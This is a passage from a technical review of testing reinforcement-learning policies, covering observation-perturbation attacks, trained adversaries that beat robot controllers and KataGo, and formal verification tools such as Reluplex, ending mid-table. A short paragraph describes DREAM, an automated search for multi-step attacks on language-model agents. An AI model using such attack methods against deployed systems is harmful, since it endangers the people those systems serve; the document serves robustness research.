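4. The environment moves to its next state according to s and a, and the agent receives its normal reward.

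The adversary's objective is to minimize the agent's return. The worst-case return, J(πʷᶜ), is the policy's expected return when h is the most damaging choice in every state.

Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, correct an earlier limit on the damage and prove that

J(π) − J(πʷᶜ) ≤ 2R/(1 − γ)² · D,

where R is the largest reward or penalty in a single step. D measures how much the adversary changes the policy's action probabilities, from 0 (no change) to 1 (completely different actions), averaged over the states the policy visits when nobody interferes.

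If R = 1 and γ = 0.99, the factor in front of D is 20,000. If the adversary can completely change the decision in one visit out of 10,000 and nowhere else on the policy's usual routes, the bound allows a loss of up to 2 points. The factor is so large because one changed decision can take the agent into unfamiliar states, where the adversary can continue to mislead it. But the adversary has to begin on a usual route, so if no permitted alteration changes a decision there, the loss is zero, however badly the policy would act elsewhere.

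*Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (2026) points out that most work on this model assumes the agent acts only on its current observation. An agent with memory might notice that its position had apparently jumped across the room, so an attack that works on a memoryless policy might not work on it.

### One gradient step

The simplest way to choose an altered observation is the fast gradient sign method, which researchers first developed for image classifiers. Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026), in *RoAd-RL*, trace its use against reinforcement-learning policies to Huang and colleagues, who showed that it could severely degrade agents trained with three different algorithms. The tester defines a loss L that grows as the network's preference for its chosen action weakens, and computes whether raising each reading would increase or decrease L. Every reading then moves by ε in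 the direction that increases the loss:

altered observation = o + ε · sign(∇ₒL).

Suppose a robot's policy takes five distance readings and scores "left" 0.045 higher than "forward". Raising the readings one at a time changes this lead at rates of 0.5, −0.8, 0.3, −0.2 and 0.6 per unit. With ε = 0.02, the attack lowers the first, third and fifth readings and raises the other two. If the rates stay constant over such small changes, the lead falls by 0.02 × 2.4 = 0.048 and the robot drives forward. Of the 32 ways to move each reading up or down by 0.02, this is the only one that changes the action.

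In a real network, the gradient changes as the readings change, so projected gradient descent takes several smaller steps (ten by default in RoAd-RL) and recomputes the gradient each time. Another variant changes only the few readings with the most influence.

These attacks make the policy less likely to choose its preferred action, without checking whether the new action is dangerous. Gross, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking*, instead try to change a stated property, such as the probability of a collision within 100 steps. In an environment small enough to model exactly, they compute this probability with and without an attack on each reading, then choose the reading where the attack changes it most. They can also compute the worst case over all permitted changes to that reading. In their five-state example,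 the policy never enters a forbidden state without an attack, but adding 1 to a single observation makes it certain to enter that state.

### Training an adversary

A gradient attack is computed for one observation at a time, but the damage may depend on a sequence of decisions. Suppose a delivery robot is approaching a staircase. One false reading would make it brake and lose a point. Another would make it drift towards the stairs with no immediate loss, but a second false reading at the top would then make it fall and lose 100 points. An attack based only on the current decision would have no basis for choosing the drift.

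Reinforcement learning can find such sequences. If the policy under test stays fixed, the adversary has an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, in which its action is the change to the observation and its reward is the negative of the agent's reward. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 paper on perturbation attacks, describes the usual design, a second network that takes the current observation as input and outputs the change to add. Because this network trains on whole episodes, it can learn to make changes that lower the agent's reward only later in the episode.

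According to *SEBA* (2025), two leading methods for training an attacker, PA-AD and OPTIMAL, each need about 4 million environment steps. They also become much less effective when the agent sees camera images, because the attacker then has to choose a change for every pixel. SEBA avoids learning a policy over all those changes and needs 160,000 environment steps. In five simulated robot tasks with image observations, it lowered the agents' rewards more than any of the gradient-based or trained attackers it was compared with.

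A trained adversary may still miss the worst sequence. The return under any permitted attack is at least the worst-case return, so a failed attack is weak evidence of robustness. Andam and colleagues therefore test each policy against a large and varied population of attackers.

Computing the worst case exactly is impractical because the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with episode length, as Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues note in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (2021). For policies with a fixed list of actions, they propose an estimate that needs less computation. At each step, their method computes a guaranteed range for each action's score over all permitted observations and lists the actions that could score highest. The agent then takes the listed action it normally rates lowest. The estimate can be too pessimistic, because loose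 ranges may add actions to the list that no permitted observation would cause. It can also be too optimistic, because the action rated lowest now may not lead to the lowest return later. Oikarinen and colleagues report that the estimate is often close to the result of checking every sequence of listed actions.

The choice of attack also affects conclusions about defences. In RoAd-RL, Mohan and colleagues tested 192 combinations of attacks and defences on agents in Lunar Lander and a motorway driving task. Some common defences did more harm than the attacks they were meant to stop, while averaging the last few observations consistently worked well. But the attacks target the policy network alone, and the defence processes the observation after the attack. The result may not hold against an adversary trained against the policy and the averaging together, which could learn to shift several consecutive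 observations in the same way.

### Scenario search for language-model agents

Agents built on language models can also fail through a sequence of steps that each look harmless, and tests that treat each prompt separately will miss these failures. *DREAM* (2025) describes an automated search for such sequences across several simulated environments. It models the target's files, internal logic and security settings as a hidden state, which the search program can learn about only from the target's responses. The program records what it learns in a graph and uses the graph to choose the next step. It scores each step for its immediate usefulness and discounts later steps, so the value it gives a whole sequence is much like a return.

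## Training an opponent to exploit a fixed policy

An opponent in a game usually can't alter what a policy observes, but it can choose moves that lead to positions the policy handles badly. A tester can look for such positions by freezing the policy (the victim) and training a second agent (the adversary) to beat it.

### What exploitability measures

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player wins, the other loses. Every such game has a value v, which is the adversary's average result when both sides play optimally. A best response to a policy π is an opponent with the highest possible average result against π. The exploitability of π is what a best response gains above the game's value:

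exploitability(π) = max u(α, π) − v,

where u(α, π) is opponent α's average result against π, and the maximum runs over all possible opponents. Exploitability is zero for an optimal policy and positive for any other.

In rock-paper-scissors, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the value of the game is 0. Suppose a policy plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent that always plays paper wins half the games and loses a quarter, so the policy's exploitability is 0.25. But the policy breaks even against an opponent that picks all three equally often, as an optimal policy would. Against an opponent that always plays scissors, it gains 0.25 per game while the optimal policy only breaks even, so it would finish above the optimal policy in a tournament full of scissors players.

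Ratings such as Elo have the same weakness, because they summarise results against a particular pool of opponents. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Bard and colleagues, 2022) compared two versions of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and other board games, that had learned to evaluate positions in different ways. One version won 77 percent of the games between them, but a trained adversary beat it in about 40 percent of games and beat the weaker version in only about 20 percent.

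Timbers and colleagues take this to mean that the stronger version is more exploitable. But if the players take each colour equally often, optimal play by both sides would give each player half the wins, and neither adversary won that many. The experiment shows which version was easier for these adversaries to beat, and better adversaries might reverse the order.

A trained adversary is only one of the possible opponents, so its true average result can't exceed that of a best response. If that result is above the game's value, the difference is a lower bound on exploitability. Otherwise, a better adversary may still exist. Researchers have computed exact best responses for a form of two-player poker with about 10¹⁴ decision points, but Go is far larger, with about 10¹⁷⁰.

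Results for Slumbot, a strong poker program, show how loose these lower bounds can be. An older search method won 522 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand in one configuration and 4,020 in another, so a tester who had tried only the first would have missed most of the weakness. The adversary that Timbers and colleagues trained won 1,259 from a reproduction of Slumbot. For comparison, a player who folded every hand would lose about 750.

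### Simulated robots that lose to a fallen opponent

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked policies that control simulated robots in two-player contests. Another team had trained these policies by self-play, against random older versions of their opponents, for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps. Each adversary trained for 20 million steps, less than 3 percent as many, in about eight hours on four processor cores. It could respond to the victim's actions but had no access to the victim's weights.

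When the victim's policy is fixed, training the adversary is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, as it is for trained attacks on observations. Here the adversary's actions move its own body, and it receives a positive reward at the end of a game if it wins and a negative reward if it loses or draws.

In one contest, a humanoid runner has to get past a humanoid blocker to reach a finish line. The adversary, playing the blocker, learned to lie contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without any contact. The adversary never stood up, yet it won 86 percent of games, compared with 47 percent for a normal opponent.

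To find out why, Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's observation of the blocker's position with a fixed, typical starting position. The table gives the blocker's win rate.

| Blocker | Runner sees the blocker | Runner doesn't see the blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Normal opponent | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

When the runner could not see its opponent, it did worse against a normal opponent but beat the adversary almost every time, even though the adversary's policy had not changed. The adversary must therefore win by influencing what the runner observes, since physical obstruction would also work on a runner that could not see it.

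The runner fell because the adversary had found particular postures that the runner handled badly, not only because those postures were unfamiliar. A blocker that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1 percent of games, even though the random blocker produced activity in the runner's network almost as unusual as the adversary did. Similarly, Korkmaz found that in Atari games a small change in a chosen direction did far more damage than random noise of the same size.

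The attack was less successful in sumo wrestling, where the adversary couldn't simply lie down because a player who falls loses. Instead, it learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88 percent of games while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the adversary won 62 and 45 percent of games, less often than the best normal opponents.

The adversary did much worse when four-legged robots replaced the humanoids. Gleave and colleagues suggest this is because the adversary's body supplies fewer of the victim's inputs (15 numbers instead of 24). But a four-legged robot is presumably also harder to topple, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having fewer inputs.

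### Training an adversary against KataGo

Wang and colleagues chose to attack KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. They estimate that it plays like a weak professional when it uses its network without tree search, and better than any human when it uses more than about 128 search visits (simulations) per move. They could run the network on any position but did not use its weights.

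The adversary has a smaller network of the same type as KataGo's and also uses tree search. Because its purpose is to exploit KataGo and not to imitate it, the adversary learns only from its own turns, whereas a program in self-play learns from both sides' moves.

The tree search needed a change too. Ordinary self-play search predicts the opponent's replies with the searching program's own network, which would be a poor guide to KataGo's moves. At each of KataGo's turns in the search tree, the adversary therefore runs KataGo's network and samples a move from its output. At its own turns, it follows the usual rule and explores the move c with the highest value of

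V(c) + k · p(c) · √(n − 1)/(1 + n(c)).

V(c) is the average evaluation of the positions already explored after move c, p(c) is the probability that the adversary's network gives to c, and k is a constant. The number of times the search has visited the current position is n, and n(c) is the number of times it has visited the position after c. The second term favours moves that the search has rarely tried. The averages and counts include only positions where it is the adversary's turn or the game has ended.

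The adversary's search models KataGo by its network alone. A more exact version runs KataGo's full tree search at each of KataGo's turns, which multiplies the computation by KataGo's number of visits. Wang and colleagues trained with the network-only version, even against victims that search.

The adversary started with random weights and would have lost almost every game against the full program, so it first played an old, weak version of KataGo and moved on to a stronger one whenever it won more than half its games. Once the adversary reached the strongest network, the longer of the two training runs gradually raised KataGo's search from 2 visits per move to 131,072. The adversary could also learn from lost games, because its training included side tasks such as predicting which player would own each point.

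To rule out the possibility that their adversary beats KataGo by being better at Go, Wang and colleagues checked that ordinary players, who lose to KataGo, can beat the adversary. They also report how much computation the adversary used, since anyone could beat KataGo by training a stronger program for longer.

### The early-pass trick

The first adversary secures one corner of the board and leaves stones scattered through the area that KataGo controls. Most human players would regard these stones as lost. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, which Go programs commonly use, KataGo gets no points for the area around the stones until it captures them. KataGo passes when it appears to have won. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game, and the adversary wins on points.

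The trained opponent won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo's strongest network when that network played without search. Training the opponent took about 20 days on one V100 graphics processor, or 0.13 percent of the computation used to train KataGo.

In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After KataGo's last move, its network always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5 percent and on average predicted a win by about 134 points, but KataGo was one move away from losing by an average of 86 points. The adversary's own, much smaller network predicted the results almost perfectly, so the positions aren't too hard for a network to judge.

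The trick depends on a scoring technicality that human players would ignore, but the loss is still an error under KataGo's own objective. Wang and colleagues note that KataGo had trained under these rules, and that they had set it to use them and switched off its options for human-like play. The trick has little practical importance, however, because it stops working when KataGo uses 32 or more visits per move.

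Wang and colleagues patched KataGo so it couldn't pass while a pass could still change the result. The patched program was about as strong as the original, and the first adversary lost every game against it. They then trained a new adversary against the patched program.

### The encircled-group attack

The new adversary wins by capturing a large group of stones. In Go, a player captures a connected group by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary first builds a small group that looks lost and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. It then slowly surrounds the ring from outside and captures it.

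| KataGo version | Visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched | 1 (no search) | 1,048 | 100% |
| Original | 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| Patched | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Original | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Original | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Original | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The paper's headline win rate of over 97 percent against KataGo at superhuman strength was measured against the original program at 4,096 visits, and it doesn't apply to the patched program or to much deeper search. The games against the original also show that the attack doesn't depend on the patch. That needed checking because the patch introduced a new weakness, which another adversary learned to exploit by creating positions where KataGo should have passed but the patch forced it to make a damaging move.

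The results at one million and ten million visits are less precise because each comes from 50 games. The 95 percent intervals for the adversary's win rate run from about 69 to 91 percent at one million visits and from about 58 to 84 percent at ten million, so the decline could be chance. Wang and colleagues also ran the ten-million-visit search in 1,024 parallel threads, which tends to weaken play for a given number of visits. KataGo still lost most of its games at ten million visits, a search that takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

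This adversary used 14 percent of KataGo's training computation, about a hundred times as much as the early-pass adversary did. Most of it went into KataGo's search during training games, so the adversary played less than 2 percent as many games as KataGo had. An earlier copy, trained with 7.6 percent of KataGo's computation, won 94 percent of games against the patched program at 4,096 visits. Simple scripted strategies, such as mirroring KataGo's moves or playing along the edge, almost never beat the patched program.

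### What KataGo misjudges

Wang and colleagues' expert player analysed a typical game. The adversary played badly from the start, and KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was above 90 percent before move 10. The adversary began the small inner group on move 20 and started to surround KataGo's ring on move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a move that a human with a few months' experience might have found. After that the ring was lost, although play continued for another 109 moves.

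In most of the games that the adversary won, KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning stayed above 99 percent for much of the game, and often fell sharply only one move before the capture. David Wu, KataGo's developer, suggests that programs like KataGo have trouble judging groups that loop around and connect to themselves. These groups are normally very rare, so the performance difference lemma implies that misjudging them would barely reduce performance in self-play.

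The network's internal activity provides some evidence for this. Wang and colleagues compared a position containing a ring with an almost identical one in which a single changed stone broke the ring. Activity was similar for both positions up to layer 25, then differed strongly in a few channels of layer 26. This shows where the network begins to treat rings differently, but not how the error arises.

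More search helps KataGo if it extends far enough ahead to include the capture. In ten decisive positions from an earlier adversary's games, KataGo had chosen a losing move with 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, it ranked a winning move first in eight of them. But the fully trained adversary set traps that KataGo had to detect further in advance. In this adversary's wins against KataGo with ten million visits, KataGo's last chance to save the game came on average 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 moves in the earlier adversary's games. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with one million visits, it still chose a losing move with one billion visits.

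### Human players and other Go programs

One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat both adversaries. Wang and colleagues also put the encircled-group adversary on a public Go server for a month, where it played over 2,300 games and ranked at roughly novice level. It was at a slight disadvantage against humans because it still used KataGo's network to predict their moves, but Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of human play would have helped much.

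Humans can also use the attack. The team's expert learned it from the adversary's game records and won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on the server, a version of KataGo run by someone else. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. The expert beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move as well. Other players have since used the attack against the Go programs ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

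When the adversary played other programs without further training, it won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1 percent) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5 percent). These rates are low, but even the best humans almost never beat either program at those settings. The adversary's search modeled its opponent's replies as KataGo's, whereas the human expert could adapt to the actual replies. These results suggest that the programs share the weakness but that exploiting it requires a somewhat different sequence of moves against each.

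Different versions of KataGo also have different weaknesses. An adversary trained against the strongest network did less well against an older and weaker one. For a time during training, the adversary attacked large groups with few empty neighbouring points, and its win rate against one very early version of KataGo fell. The researchers think this version didn't detect the danger but made so many unnecessary defensive moves that it often saved the group by chance.

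The AlphaZero results provide independent support. Like Wang and colleagues, Timbers and colleagues used the victim's network to predict its moves during search. They trained the adversary against AlphaZero with 1 simulation per move, then gradually increased the number to 800, and the adversary's win rate rose to around 90 percent. Wang and colleagues read the published graph as showing 90 percent against AlphaZero without search and 65 percent at 800 simulations. Either figure is above 50 percent. Without the gradual increase, the adversary won only 20 to 40 percent of games, which alone would have been no evidence that AlphaZero was exploitable.

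It's less clear whether this AlphaZero was superhuman. Wang and colleagues' estimates for 800 simulations range from the top 300 human players to slightly above the best human. The program is proprietary, so they couldn't test it themselves.

In small games where Timbers and colleagues could compute the exact best response, their method usually found at least 95 percent of the available gain. Nobody knows what share it finds in Go.

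### From Go to other agents

There are fairly strong reasons to expect similar weaknesses in other policies. Trained adversaries have beaten robot controllers, a poker program and two separately developed Go programs. KataGo had been public since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of the many professionals and enthusiasts who used it had found either attack. Heavy use by skilled people is therefore weak evidence that a policy has no such weakness. But the mixed results in sumo show that the method doesn't always succeed, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

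These experiments also favoured the adversary, because the victim never changed, the simulator was exact, and the adversary could lose as often as necessary. The encircled-group adversary played about a million training games. An attacker who can only meet a robot or a car in the real world can't practise like this, but the developer of that robot or car can if the simulator is accurate. An attacker may not need a copy of the system if someone has already found an attack on a similar one, which is how humans beat other Go programs.

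The zero-sum condition is harder to replace. In a zero-sum game, no opponent can do better on average than the game's value against an optimal policy, so if an adversary does, the victim's policy is not optimal. Driving is not zero-sum because road users also need to cooperate, and Gleave and colleagues point out that even an optimal policy may be exploitable there. For example, a pedestrian can hold up a careful car indefinitely by repeatedly stepping into the road, but driving on would be worse than waiting.

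An adversary rewarded for causing collisions can also ram the victim. To find the victim's wrong decisions, the tester has to restrict the adversary, perhaps to legal driving, and check whether a competent reference driver would have avoided the crash.

Recent work on driving also uses trained adversaries. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) replaces the rule-following cars around an existing driving agent with cars trained to make it fail, and reports that the agent's performance fell. This is the closest counterpart to the Go experiments. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) models the attacker and driver as players in a general-sum game instead of a zero-sum one, so one side's gain need not equal the other's loss.

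Other researchers train the attacker to choose when to attack. In *Sharpening the Spear* (2025), the attacker first imitates recordings of successful attacks and then improves by reinforcement learning, which lets it depart from the recordings where imitating them works poorly. The paper reports that it consistently outperformed earlier attacks in several driving scenarios. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026) describes an attacker of this kind that did about as much damage with only a few interventions as one that interferes continuously, and calls resistance to such well-timed disturbances an open problem.

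## Proving that a set of inputs contains no wrong decision

Unlike a search, a verifier covers every input in a set at once, including inputs that no test run or trained opponent would produce. For small networks, it can often prove that no input in the set leads to a forbidden action.

### The verifier's question

A verification query consists of a network, a set of inputs and a set of forbidden outputs. The verifier checks whether any of these inputs leads to a forbidden output. It can prove that none does, return one that does (a counterexample), or stop undecided, often because it has run out of time. Papers usually report the first two results as UNSAT and SAT, because the verifier treats the query as a list of conditions and looks for an input that satisfies them all.

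Suppose a controller takes two sensor readings, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and outputs a speed y, with negative values for reverse. Its network has two hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ − 2h₂

The property is that y stays below 1.8.

The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Over the whole square of inputs, 2x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 2, so h₁ lies between 0 and 2. x₁ + x₂ − 1 lies between −1 and 1, so h₂ lies between 0 and 1. These bounds put y between 0 − 2 × 1 = −2 and 2 − 0 = 2. The limit of 1.8 is inside this range, so this method can't determine whether the property holds.

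This range is too wide. Its lower bound of −2 requires h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 1 at the same point, but h₂ equals 1 only at the corner (1, 1), where h₁ is also 1. The true minimum is −1. Interval arithmetic treats the two units as independent, although both depend on the same inputs. The error shrinks as the boxes get smaller, so the verifier splits the square and repeats the calculation on each piece.

| Part of the square | Range of h₁ | Range of h₂ | Range of y | Answer |
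|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | −2 to 2 | Undecided |
| x₁ up to 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | −1 to 1 | Proved |
| x₁ from 0.5 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | −2 to 2 | Undecided |
| x₁ from 0.5, x₂ from 0.5 | 0 to 1.5 | 0 to 1 | −2 to 1.5 | Proved |
| x₁ from 0.5, x₂ up to 0.5 | 0.5 to 2 | 0 to 0.5 | −0.5 to 2 | Undecided |

The bounds are inconclusive for the last box, so the verifier runs the network on some inputs from it. At the corner (1, 0), h₁ is 2 and h₂ is 0, so y = 2, which is a counterexample. Anyone can confirm it by running the network once. The violating inputs fill less than 1 percent of the square, and 100 random inputs would miss them more often than not. If the limit had been 2.1, the first pass would have proved the property for every input in the square by adding a few numbers.

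Corsi and colleagues checked their Jumping World agents with ProVe, a tool of this kind that splits undecided boxes until they reach a minimum size. Some tiny boxes along the border between safe and unsafe inputs can therefore remain undecided.

A policy that picks the action with the highest score needs a slightly different check. Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli (2020), in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification*, point out that the check must show which score is higher, and separate bounds on each score may not show that. For example, suppose "left" scores x + 0.1 and "forward" scores x, with x between 0 and 1. "Left" always scores higher, but the two ranges, 0.1 to 1.1 and 0 to 1, overlap. If x's range is split into eleven equal pieces, the score ranges no longer overlap within any piece. A verifier can also directly bound the difference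 between the scores, which is always 0.1 here.

Bounds over a large box can be extremely loose. Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli tested Neurify, a verifier based on interval analysis, on a network whose output varied by only about 0.0091 over the whole input box, judging by ten million sampled inputs. Neurify computed a range 11 wide. The highest and lowest of 20 sampled outputs were 0.0063 apart, which is much closer, but that range can't support a proof because it leaves out some of the network's outputs.

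A verifier is sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it always reaches a definite answer given enough time and memory. Interval arithmetic without splitting is sound but incomplete, as the first row of the table shows.

### Checking every case

The only nonlinear operation in the example is max(0, z), known as a ReLU. Each ReLU unit either outputs zero or passes z through unchanged. Once the verifier fixes which case applies to each unit, the network is linear, and linear programming can find its highest output exactly.

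The example has four cases. If both units are zero, y = 0. If only h₂ is positive, y = 2 − 2x₁ − 2x₂, which is negative there. If only h₁ is positive, y = 2x₁ − x₂, which reaches 2 at (1, 0). This point is a counterexample, so the verifier can skip the fourth case.

The number of cases doubles with each unit, so a network with 300 units has 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a solver that avoids most of them. The solver represents each unit by two variables, one for the value before the max and one for the value after, and initially allows them to be inconsistent. It then repairs one inconsistency at a time, and splits a unit into its two cases only after repairing that unit five times.

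Each split also narrows the possible ranges of other units, sometimes enough to show that a unit is always zero or always positive. Katz and colleagues often found that they needed to split only about 10 percent of the units. They tested Reluplex and five general-purpose solvers on eight simple queries about aircraft networks, with a limit of four hours per query. Reluplex solved all eight in under two minutes each, while the best of the other solvers solved three. The controller and robot studies below use Marabou, a solver that builds on Reluplex.

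No known method avoids the doubling in every case, because the problem is NP-complete. This means that a proposed counterexample is easy to check, but finding one is as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Katz and colleagues prove this by turning a classic problem of that kind, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of clauses such as "a is true, or b is false, or c is true", and the task is to find values of the variables that satisfy every clause. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a network can compute this clause as

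1 − max(0, 1 − (a + (1 − b) + c)),

which is 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it doesn't. The network adds up the results for all n clauses. Asking whether its output can equal n is then the same as asking whether the puzzle has a solution, so a verifier that was always fast would also solve every 3-SAT puzzle fast.

The inputs have to be 0 or 1 for this to work, while a verifier allows everything in between. The condition that the paper adds to exclude intermediate values fails as printed, because an input of 0.5 also meets it. But the proof is easy to repair. One can require

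max(0, 0.5 − x) + max(0, x − 0.5) = 0.5

for each input x, which between 0 and 1 holds only at the two ends.

NP-completeness describes the worst case, so a particular policy may be much easier to verify. Query time is hard to predict from the network's size alone.

### Bounding the output with straight lines

Linear bound propagation is a compromise between intervals and exact case analysis. If a unit's input z can range from a negative value l to a positive value u, then max(0, z) is at most u(z − l)/(u − l) and at least αz, for any α from 0 to 1. Bounding every unit this way gives output bounds that are linear in the inputs, so they retain some of the dependence that intervals lose.

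In the example, suppose the tester wants to know how far y can fall. The lines give h₁ ≥ α(2x₁ − x₂) and h₂ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2, so

y ≥ α(2x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂).

With α = 0 or α = 1, the right side can fall to −2, which is no better than the bound from interval arithmetic. With α = 0.5, it equals −1.5x₂, which never falls below −1.5. The verifier α,β-CROWN therefore adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to tighten the bound.

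When the bound is still too loose, the verifier splits a unit into its two cases. If h₂ is zero, y = h₁, which is at least 0. If h₂ is positive, it equals x₁ + x₂ − 1, and the lower line for h₁ with α = 1 gives y ≥ 2 − 3x₂, which is at least −1. The lower of the two bounds, −1, is the true minimum, so one split is enough here. This combination of bounding and splitting is called branch and bound.

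Verifiers can split either the inputs or the network's units. Halving each of Jumping World's eight inputs once gives 256 boxes, but halving each of the 28,224 pixel values an Atari agent sees would give far too many to check. The tool PyRAT therefore splits the inputs for small problems and the units for larger networks.

Probabilistic methods can handle larger problems, but they don't provide certainty. According to Marzari and colleagues, early versions either relied on restrictive assumptions about the noise or focused on classifiers. A newer method, PT-LiRPA, combines linear bounds with probabilistic reasoning to put an upper limit on the probability of an unsafe action within a region, without assuming a particular kind of noise. This limit may be enough for sensor noise, but it's less reassuring against a deliberate attacker.

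### How current tools compare

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report on the field's annual contest. Tools earn 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, get nothing for an undecided query, and lose 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers usually don't know the right answers in advance. If one tool claims a proof and another claims a violation, they run the network on the second tool's counterexample and count the violation only if the counterexample works. Of the seven ranked tools, which did not include Marabou, α,β-CROWN came first, followed by NeuralSAT and PyRAT.

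Most of these benchmarks were not policies, but Marzari and colleagues' survey compares tools on policies for CartPole, LunarLander and two aircraft tasks, in which the verifier must show that sensor noise can't cause an unsafe action. Many tools took similar amounts of time on an older aircraft benchmark, but their times differed more on the reinforcement-learning tasks, where bound propagation outperformed exact solvers as the number of queries grew. α,β-CROWN and ModelVerification.jl scaled best. The survey recommends exact solvers mainly for debugging, when the tester wants concrete counterexamples.

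It also classes PyRAT and another tool, nnenum, as sound but not complete, but in Kaulen and colleagues' report, the tools' developers describe both as complete for ReLU networks. The label may depend on the tool's settings, so a tester should check what the chosen configuration guarantees.

Rounding errors can also make a verifier unsound. Reluplex is sound and complete in exact arithmetic, but Katz and colleagues implemented it with floating-point numbers for speed. They limited the accumulated rounding error but acknowledged that this doesn't guarantee soundness. PyRAT's developers say their tool accounts for floating-point rounding.

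### Aircraft collision avoidance

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. The original policy was a lookup table of over two gigabytes, computed by solving a decision problem. Engineers trained 45 networks to reproduce it in under three megabytes. Each network has five inputs, such as the other aircraft's distance and speed, and 300 ReLU units in six layers. It scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to either side.

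Earlier certification methods included 1.5 million simulated encounters, which can't rule out errors between the tested points. The table lists seven of the ten properties that Katz and colleagues checked.

| Situation and rule | Networks | Outcome | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, slower aircraft: the score for "clear" stays within a limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 undecided | 110 hours for the proofs |
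| Distant, slower aircraft: "clear" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 counterexamples | 23 hours |
| Aircraft directly ahead: never advise "clear" (two versions) | 42 each | All proved | 11 hours |
| Aircraft near and approaching from the left: advise "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never advise a strong turn | 1 | Undecided | Timed out |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": advise "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |

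The 41 proofs in the first row took about 1.5 million splits in total, a tiny fraction of the possible cases. The counterexample in the last row confirmed a discrepancy with the lookup table that had also appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain that network.

The 35 counterexamples in the second row turned out to be acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so after advising a turn they may keep advising it even when the other aircraft is far away. The verifier's results were correct, but the rule was stricter than the designers needed.

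Larger input sets also take longer to verify. For one input, Katz and colleagues proved in 6 seconds that no change of up to 0.01 in any reading would alter the advice. Proving the same for changes of up to 0.1 took 4 hours.

### Schedulers and video streaming

The ACAS Xu networks learned to copy a table. In *Verifying Deep-RL-Driven Systems* (2019), Kazak, Barrett and colleagues instead verified policies that had learned from reward, and they believe they were the first to do so. Their tool, Verily, used Marabou on a laptop to check a scheduler for cloud computers (DeepRM), a program that chooses video quality (Pensieve) and an internet congestion controller (Custard).

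One rule for DeepRM requires the policy to schedule one of the five small jobs waiting in the queue when the computer's processor and memory are half in use. Another requires it to wait when the computer is fully occupied. For Pensieve, a natural rule is that the next request should not drop to standard definition if recent high-definition segments all arrived quickly.

Verily found fairly simple counterexamples to several of the properties. Kazak and colleagues caution that some of these systems include ordinary code that overrides the network in such situations, so a bad output from the network needn't become a bad action. They suggest using counterexamples to decide where overrides are needed. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) examined DeepRM, Pensieve and the congestion controller Aurora, and reports that verifying them was feasible because they are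 moderately sized.

### Robot navigation

In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (2022), Amir, Corsi and colleagues provide clear evidence that policies with similar reward scores can behave differently. They trained 780 policies for a small wheeled robot, all with success rates of at least 96 percent. Each network has nine inputs (seven lidar distances, plus the angle and distance to the target), two hidden layers of 16 units, and three actions: forward, left and right. Turning doesn't change the robot's position, so only "forward" can cause a collision.

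Marabou checked three collision rules, for an obstacle straight ahead, slightly to the left or slightly to the right. Each rule's input set includes only readings that leave the robot room to turn, so driving forward is always a mistake. Marabou usually finished each check within seconds. For each training method, the table gives the number of policies, out of 260, that were proved to follow each rule.

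| Training method | Obstacle to the left | Obstacle ahead | Obstacle to the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDQN (a variant of DQN) | 1 | 12 | 2 |
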